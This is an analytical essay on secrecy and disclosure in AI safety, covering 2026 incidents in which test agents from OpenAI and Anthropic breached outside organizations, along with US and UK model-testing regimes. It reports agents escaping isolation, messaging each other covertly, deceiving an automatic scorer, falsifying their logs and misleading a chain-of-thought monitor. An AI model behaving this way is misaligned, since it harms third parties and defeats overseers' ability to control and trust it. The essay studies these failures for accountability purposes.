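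Outsiders would also find it harder to prove their claims about AI than about cryptography. A codebreaker can settle an argument by reading an encrypted message, and NIST didn't deny that Blaze's method worked. If researchers report that a model deceived them, its developer can reply that the test was unrealistic or that the model misunderstood the task, and the developer may be right. Each additional reviewer is therefore likely to achieve less in AI than in cryptography, at least until there are better tests for alignment.

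The patent study measured invention in general rather than safety, but its split between contractors and other applicants is relevant to a classified AI project. If AI safety research worked the same way, cleared companies that could share methods with each other might lose little from secrecy, while academics and small firms without clearance would fall behind or move to other subjects. The gap in later inventions appeared three to four years after the secret ones, which is a long time in AI research. A project that planned to bring in outside safety experts later might find that many had stopped working on the problem.

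## What AI companies' disclosures have revealed and missed

Between January and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers while the companies were testing the models' hacking skills. The companies had meant to confine the tests to isolated machines. Both companies keep their models and methods as trade secrets, so they had wide discretion over what to disclose, and both published long accounts. These accounts are some of the best available evidence on whether openness by private developers makes AI safer.

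### Who noticed the breaches

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came from a victim on July 16. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its own systems had flagged the intrusion, and its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own machines.

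Hugging Face could tell that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had done the hacking, but not whose agents they were. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone could download. In fact, most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released.

At first, OpenAI didn't know it was responsible for the attack either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it found its connection to the attack the next day. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility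 when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been canceled. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on July 21.

Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, Claude models had breached three organizations, with the first breach in April. Anthropic told the organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

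The search also missed a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic found it in August in a batch of overlooked records, which it came across while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | When the victim or the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Attack public on July 16, OpenAI's role on July 21 |
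| Claude models breach three organizations | From April | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | First victims on July 27, public on July 30 |
| A Claude model breaches a fourth organization | January | Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR | Public in September |
| AI access to Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | Notice to the Australian government | Government on September 10, 84 days later |
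| Google incident | May | A press report, which Google then confirmed | Public in September |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July cases within a week of discovering them. Most of the delay came before discovery, when nobody at either company was looking. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would not have shortened that period, but it could matter more in cases like Google's, where the company confirmed an incident only after journalists had reported it.

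The strongest evidence for openness here is that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, by Anthropic's account, to begin the review that found its own breaches. Without it, Anthropic might not have searched in July, and its victims might still not know about the breaches. Soviet engineers who stored waste similar to what exploded near Kyshtym never got that kind of warning.

These incidents are also a poor guide to which company is safest. Anthropic's count rose from zero to three to four as it searched more records, and a developer that never searched would report none. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* presents the January case as bad news for Anthropic. It was, but a less thorough company would have avoided such coverage. If the public punishes companies for the incidents they find, companies have a reason to search less carefully.

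### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how earlier warnings failed to reach the right people. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security investigation. Its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant. Their staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents were communicating again.

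Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Ordinary divisions within the company, rather than any classification rule, kept the May observation from the people who needed it in July. Similarly, a flaw in the RBMK reactor's control rods had been measured before the Chernobyl accident, but the operators never received this information in a form they could use.

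OpenAI also had software that might have caught the agents. Many of its models reason in writing before they act, and the software checked this reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. OpenAI used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the attack.

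The tests also ran without many of the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later gave the model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and found that this could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So the public version of a model can be much safer than the one employees use, even when both have the same weights, and a safety report on the public version wouldn't reveal the difference.

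### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack, although many recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

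The investigators also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents already had a way to produce the answers, so better protection for the answers would not have solved the problem. Developers rely on automatic scorers to judge whether a model is capable or safe, so a model that works hard to deceive the scorers also makes other test results less trustworthy.

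At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records examined contained entries the agents had falsified. All the known falsifications were small experiments, but there may have been better-hidden ones. Anyone who investigates an AI accident from the system's own logs may have this problem, whether or not the project is secret.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and began with about 285 records that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 records from a broader search, which they think covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. A reviewer who sees only the first batch of records a company provides may get a misleading picture even if the company is being helpful.

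The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions. It excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether there had been similar incidents, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. The investigators couldn't run the main model or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report, and removed some details of how the model had been trained and used.

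There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze the records. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that took them some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had deceived them. They accepted no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of its computing services.

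Forlini criticized OpenAI for leaving the agents' exact instructions out of its report. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited which method the agents could use. But according to The Decoder, METR had said beforehand that a full investigation would also have to trace the misbehavior to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months. The public now has a detailed account of one week in July but much less information about the months of training before it.

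### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. A configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The company thought the models had attacked real organizations because they believed the organizations were part of the exercise. It also noted that its newest model had stopped when it realized its target was real.

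After more analysis, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had carried out one of the attacks, usually continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward finishing its task and that its behavior was reckless. The newest model, whose case had seemed reassuring, kept attacking in most of the reruns.

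Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. It had published quickly to tell people about the breaches, which seems reasonable, since the victims needed to secure their systems right away and could wait for an explanation of the model's motives. But its first account was wrong in a way that favored the company, and readers could not check it. Anthropic has since published the record of the Mythos 5 attack so that others can check its account.

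Other results in the second account would be useful to any developer. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written argument that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. OpenAI relies on similar monitoring, so its repairs may have the same weakness.

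Anthropic also widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It has given METR eight weeks, or longer if both agree, to investigate all four breaches. METR has access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. These terms are much better than the ones OpenAI gave in July.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing. If the monitoring raises a severe alarm, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

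Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Before restarting, Anthropic installed a system that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, and it asked outside testers to adopt stricter rules.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had taken other precautions before the July disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training because a model was learning to score well without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. These steps are evidence that a company can slow down for safety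 without public pressure. But Anthropic did not publish this account until August 31, and competitors with similar faults in their training exercises could have used it in the spring.

The same account admits that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that is where the breaches happened.

It isn't yet clear whether the repairs have reduced accidents. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training for the second time in three months. The first repairs may have been inadequate, or better monitoring may have caught something the company would have missed earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the accident rate, because nobody outside knows how many test runs there were before and after the changes.

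### What reviewers see when nothing has gone wrong

Companies also let outsiders review their regular safety reports. Three METR reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 show how much the terms can vary.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claims about misaligned models using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block the review but asked only for small changes, and the reviewers didn't alter their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the company's report can find gaps in its reasoning but not evidence that the company left out.

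For the two reviews published in November, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three recent models the company had never released, the last of which finished training in September or October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. People who read only Anthropic's report wouldn't have known that a well-informed reviewer thought this.

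METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the public could see little of the evidence. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The concern about giving others a roadmap is essentially Aschenbrenner's argument for protecting algorithmic secrets. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing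 text raises that concern and how much was only commercially sensitive, since the same sentence may be both.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free computing. METR therefore doesn't have the usual conflict of interest of a paid auditor, but it needs the companies' permission to return. A reviewer in that position may hesitate to be as critical as the evidence warrants, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

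### Whether companies are becoming more open

Two indices have tried to measure disclosure across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses adequately. These include the data a model learned from, the computing power used, the risks tested for, and how people use the product. Companies can submit the information themselves, and the researchers collect it for those that don't.

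*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, found that companies' average transparency score had fallen to about 40, after rising from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image generation company, scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their products.

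Some of the fall occurred because the researchers revised the index's questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which disclosed little. The index weights every item equally, so a company can earn as much for describing its data suppliers as for describing a dangerous capability. IBM's score reveals little about the safety of frontier AI, because IBM doesn't build the most capable models. The index also records whether a company has disclosed something but doesn't check whether the disclosure is true.

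The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to measuring safety. A panel of independent experts gives each company a letter grade based on what it has published and its answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies were in the D range. None got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control and other existential risks. A year earlier, Anthropic had received an overall grade of C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+.

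The leading companies' safety grades rose slightly while average transparency fell. The two results are compatible because they cover different companies and questions. The grades depend on the judgment of a small panel chosen by an institute that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and the panel had to rely mostly on what companies chose to publish or report. The two companies with the best grades in December 2025 were the ones whose models broke into other organizations over the following months. Evidently, a company can publish a good safety policy without applying it to every internal test.

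### Models that never reach the public

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. In Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues argued that rules focused on released products leave internal deployment largely ungoverned. They worried that a misaligned model could influence its successors unnoticed, and that a company could escape democratic control if it automated its research. They proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, specify who may use a model and for what, and share key information with selected government bodies.

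The 2026 breaches fit the general warning, although they involved agents in tests rather than models that employees were using for research. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so no product launch would have triggered a public safety report on it.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, of the research organization GovAI, made a similar point to reporters in September. Chan said that models inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that developers often haven't switched on internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name any. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish don't reflect how they actually use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already confirmed that the models in their incidents ran without the usual safeguards, because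 a test of dangerous capabilities has to measure what the model can do without them. But containing the model then depends entirely on isolating the test machines.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these internal risks. But the public doesn't see the summaries, and a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it releases the model.

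The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer, so lawyers could argue about whether the act covers the attack. The act doesn't require the company to tell the victim, although other laws on data breaches may.

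New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In both states the deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident, so a company doesn't miss it by leaving its records unchecked for three months, as happened with the first of the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A code of practice that many of the companies have signed gives them two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. Most of these duties depend on the company placing the model on the European market. The act exempts research and testing before that point, and its preamble indicates that a model used only for a company's internal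 processes may also be exempt, provided the use isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months before European regulators were entitled to a full report.

Under these laws, companies mostly disclose more to governments than to the public. That helps with accidents and theft, since officials can act on a confidential report. It helps less with abuse of power, because if officials and a company agree to hide something, voters who might object won't have seen the report.

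### What the comparison with a classified project is missing

No classified laboratory has published records of similar tests, so nobody can compare its accident rate with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A military laboratory might well have prevented these breaches by using a network with no physical connection to the internet, where an agent that escaped its test machine couldn't have reached Hugging Face. But a company can build such a network too, and a government laboratory that lent its model to an outside contractor could make the same configuration mistake as Anthropic's partner.

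A victim would presumably notice an attack from a classified laboratory as easily as Hugging Face did, but would find it harder to learn who was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection. Officials at a classified project might need permission to tell a victim that the attack came from a secret model, because the warning would reveal the model's existence and some of its capabilities.

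Private companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its November reviews, and news of a breach or a missed safety threshold could lower the share price. OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack only after Hugging Face had published its own account and reported the intrusion to the police, so the case isn't evidence of what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had noticed. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence that a company will disclose problems voluntarily, because the victims Anthropic reached didn't know they had been hacked. But OpenAI had just made a similar admission, which probably made Anthropic's easier.

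## Secret AI testing in the United States and published testing in Britain

No government is known to be building a frontier model in a classified project. However, the United States keeps much of its testing of private companies' models secret, while Britain tests models from some of the same companies and publishes some of its findings. The comparison is limited because a classified project would hide development as well as tests.

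### The American review of new models

President Trump signed the order that created the American reviews on June 2, 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the NSA runs the classified benchmarks. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has the same conflict of interest it had over the Data Encryption Standard.

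Agencies finished the framework for the reviews by the August 1 deadline, but the White House didn't publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds for models were classified, but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman said so, calling the process "productive". OpenAI didn't have to say what the reviewers tested, what they found, or whether it changed the model as a result.

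Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies on August 7 for the framework, its legal basis, the names of participants and the terms they accepted. It also asked about Gold Eagle, a related government program that handles access to powerful cyber models. The agencies didn't produce the records, and Protect Democracy sued within a month. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already under review and Congress might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections that Gold Eagle needed.

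The first release of records came quickly, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything in the 132 pages was blacked out. Marcus learned little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

The second response, on October 30, contained no records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of 30 records, totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed three exemptions for it, covering classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged material such as internal deliberations.

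The first of these claims is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. The document may contain some classified passages, or an official may have classified it later. The 2009 order on classification allows officials to do this even after someone has requested a document, though under stricter conditions. The deliberation exemption also looks weak for a finished policy, since courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide rules they apply. The law also requires agencies to release whatever they can separate from exempt material, but the government says the framework contains nothing it can separate.

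### Who objects, and the case for keeping the tests private

More than 25 organizations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September, asking it to publish its framework for reviewing frontier AI models. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. The organizations objected partly on competition grounds, because the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller developers and those that publish their weights. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption, abuse, and mistakes that openness could have prevented.

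The White House answered that national security tests may contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson as saying that, for the other tests, being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which describes a policy but gives no reason for it.

A columnist at Semafor made a better case for secret testing. He conceded that nobody would accept it for drugs or cars, but he thought the AI reviews were mainly a way for the government to get an early look at new capabilities, which could help with both cyberattacks and defense and which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubted that the government was hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and private companies know more about this than officials do.

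This is a fair reason to hide some of the material. If a new model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the government should tell the software's maker before it tells the public. Secret test questions also make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the framework's general rules. An attacker learns little from knowing how the government chooses a model for review, who conducts the review, or what happens if the model does badly. The companies that would gain most from gaming the rules have already seen a draft, though it may have left out the classified thresholds.

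If the columnist is right that the government has no good safety test to hide, the problem with secrecy is instead that people may assume a model the government reviewed is safe, when the reviewers only wanted to know how well it could hack. The name "pre-release review" encourages that assumption, and only publishing the framework or the results could correct it.

### The federal testing center

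The United States used to publish more of its AI testing. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's small AI testing center, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone choosing a model could use its finding that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

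The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials also said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This claim is less certain because both spoke anonymously, to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

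Critics quoted in the article worried that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of computing services, equal to 4% of that budget, in their brief investigation of OpenAI's agents.

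The center has also lost staff and has no permanent leader. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute now runs the center as well. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

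These problems might have reduced what the center published even without a decision to keep its work secret, because a short-staffed center may have fewer results. People outside can't tell whether it is testing models and hiding the findings or has mostly stopped testing, and those would call for different remedies.

The tests also lag behind the technology. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods measured only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent can get the right result and still do something harmful along the way. Detecting this requires reviewing the record of its steps, which takes a lot of labor or, as METR found, another AI model that may make mistakes.

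### Who gets access, and who advises the president

The White House has also gained influence over who can use the most powerful cyber models. Anthropic had chosen which organizations could use its Mythos model through a program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two sources, that both companies' partner lists now required government approval through Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary.

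There are good reasons to involve officials in choosing who gets early access to such a model. They may know better than a company which power grid or bank most needs help finding its weaknesses, or that an applicant is a front for a foreign government. But early access is valuable, and officials could use it to reward friends. Protect Democracy's records request included the names of the framework's "trusted partners", but for now outsiders cannot check whether political allies are favored.

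In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

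The group has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027, if the count starts from the October 4 announcement. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, also covers civil liberties. It proposes examining whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.

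Such a duty would help officials respond to accidents and thefts, but the public wouldn't necessarily learn anything from it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued to the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The appointments alone don't prove this, and Clayton has cited two agencies outside the intelligence community, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, as models for managing risk.

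### The voluntary accord

Five days before he announced the task force, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks that each company is to have: internal controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and board oversight of the arrangement. The companies signed the accord voluntarily, and Trump called it "self-policing".

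On December 3, the task force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

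The accord could address a weakness because it covers a model's behavior inside the company as well as the finished product. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the announced milestones requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. The first deadline has not passed, so it is too early to judge the results.

The White House said that officials and companies at the same meeting had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but the reported statement includes no evidence that cryptographers could check, and they learned from DES and TETRA to ask for more than an official assurance.

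### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has applied much stronger pressure over the limits a developer sets on the use of its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military used Claude in classified systems. By early 2026 they were arguing about the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

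In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it usually applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. It issued two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California struck down one in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

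The appeals court accepted that Anthropic could manipulate the software the military depended on. The government had dropped its claim that the company could do this to the military version after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

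Nearly every AI developer trains and updates its own models, so this part of the reasoning could apply to others. Anthropic made a similar point in its October request for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

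Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely" supply chain risks. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the military's suppliers are mostly weapons developers, so a model they can't use for weapons is no use to them. He could also reasonably argue, on democratic grounds, that elected officials rather than a company's executives should decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

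Still, the label goes well beyond taking the Pentagon's business elsewhere, because it also stops other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars. A poorer developer might have dropped its limits instead, and any developer can now see what refusing might cost.

In the dispute, Anthropic kept its restrictions, argued for them in public and won in one court, which a government laboratory couldn't have done. Engineers in a classified project could object to using its system for mass surveillance, but the government would own the system and set the terms, and the public might never hear about the disagreement. The company's independence has been a check on abuse of power by officials, though an expensive one. Nothing similar protects the public from a company that wants to abuse its own power.

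### What Britain publishes and withholds

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, if the Associated Press' comparison is right. The institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, and it doesn't certify models as safe. In 2024 it said it would publish some of its results but keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers couldn't game the tests.

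The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, is a useful test of the argument that evaluations of offensive cyber capabilities should be kept private. The institute reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

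Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

Network defenders could see from the published figures how urgently they needed to improve, but the figures included no instructions for carrying out any of the 32 steps. A rival government might learn something from them about how far ahead Anthropic was. But Anthropic had already announced the model and described its hacking abilities, so the institute mainly added independent confirmation. The decision to publish would be harder if the developer had kept the model secret.

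The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, for every system they examined. An expert took about ten minutes to find one for a model's safeguards against biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The report didn't name the two models or print the jailbreaks.

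Withholding the jailbreaks is easy to justify, because anyone could have used them. Withholding the names is more debatable. It may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents customers from choosing the better-protected model and reduces public pressure on the weaker company. Other developers can still learn from the result that much stronger safeguards are possible.

The table compares the two testing programs using the six kinds of information that an AI project could hide.

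| What could be hidden | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Companies keep them | Companies keep them |
| Algorithmic secrets | Companies keep them | Companies keep them |
| Capabilities | Classified benchmarks and thresholds, with no duty to publish results | Publishes scores for some named models, withholds test details |
| Safety test results | The federal center has stopped publishing | Publishes some, at times without naming the model |
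| Incidents | Mostly left to companies, though the task force may consider a duty to tell the government | Mostly left to companies |
| The project's existence | The reviews are public knowledge, but the rules and official list of participants are not | The institute's work is public, though it doesn't announce every test |

American secrecy mainly covers capabilities, safety results and the rules for the reviews. Neither program gives the government the weights or training methods, which Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect, and the companies remain responsible for guarding them.

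### Whether the tests have made AI safer

The clearest evidence that government testing can make a product safer predates the current secrecy. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

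The testers got the flaws fixed by reporting them to the company privately, so a government doesn't have to publish a flaw immediately to get it fixed. It does need capable staff, enough access to find the flaw, and a developer willing to act. The secret American reviews may now be producing similar fixes. The public knows about the 2025 cases only because OpenAI described them afterward.

No one has shown that Britain's publications have reduced accidents, and a comparison with the United States can't show whether they have. OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same models in both countries, so when the British institute finds a flaw, the fix reaches Americans too. The American arrangement is also only a few months old. If a later model turns out to be safer, the cause could be a government test, a company's own work, or embarrassment over the 2026 breaches.

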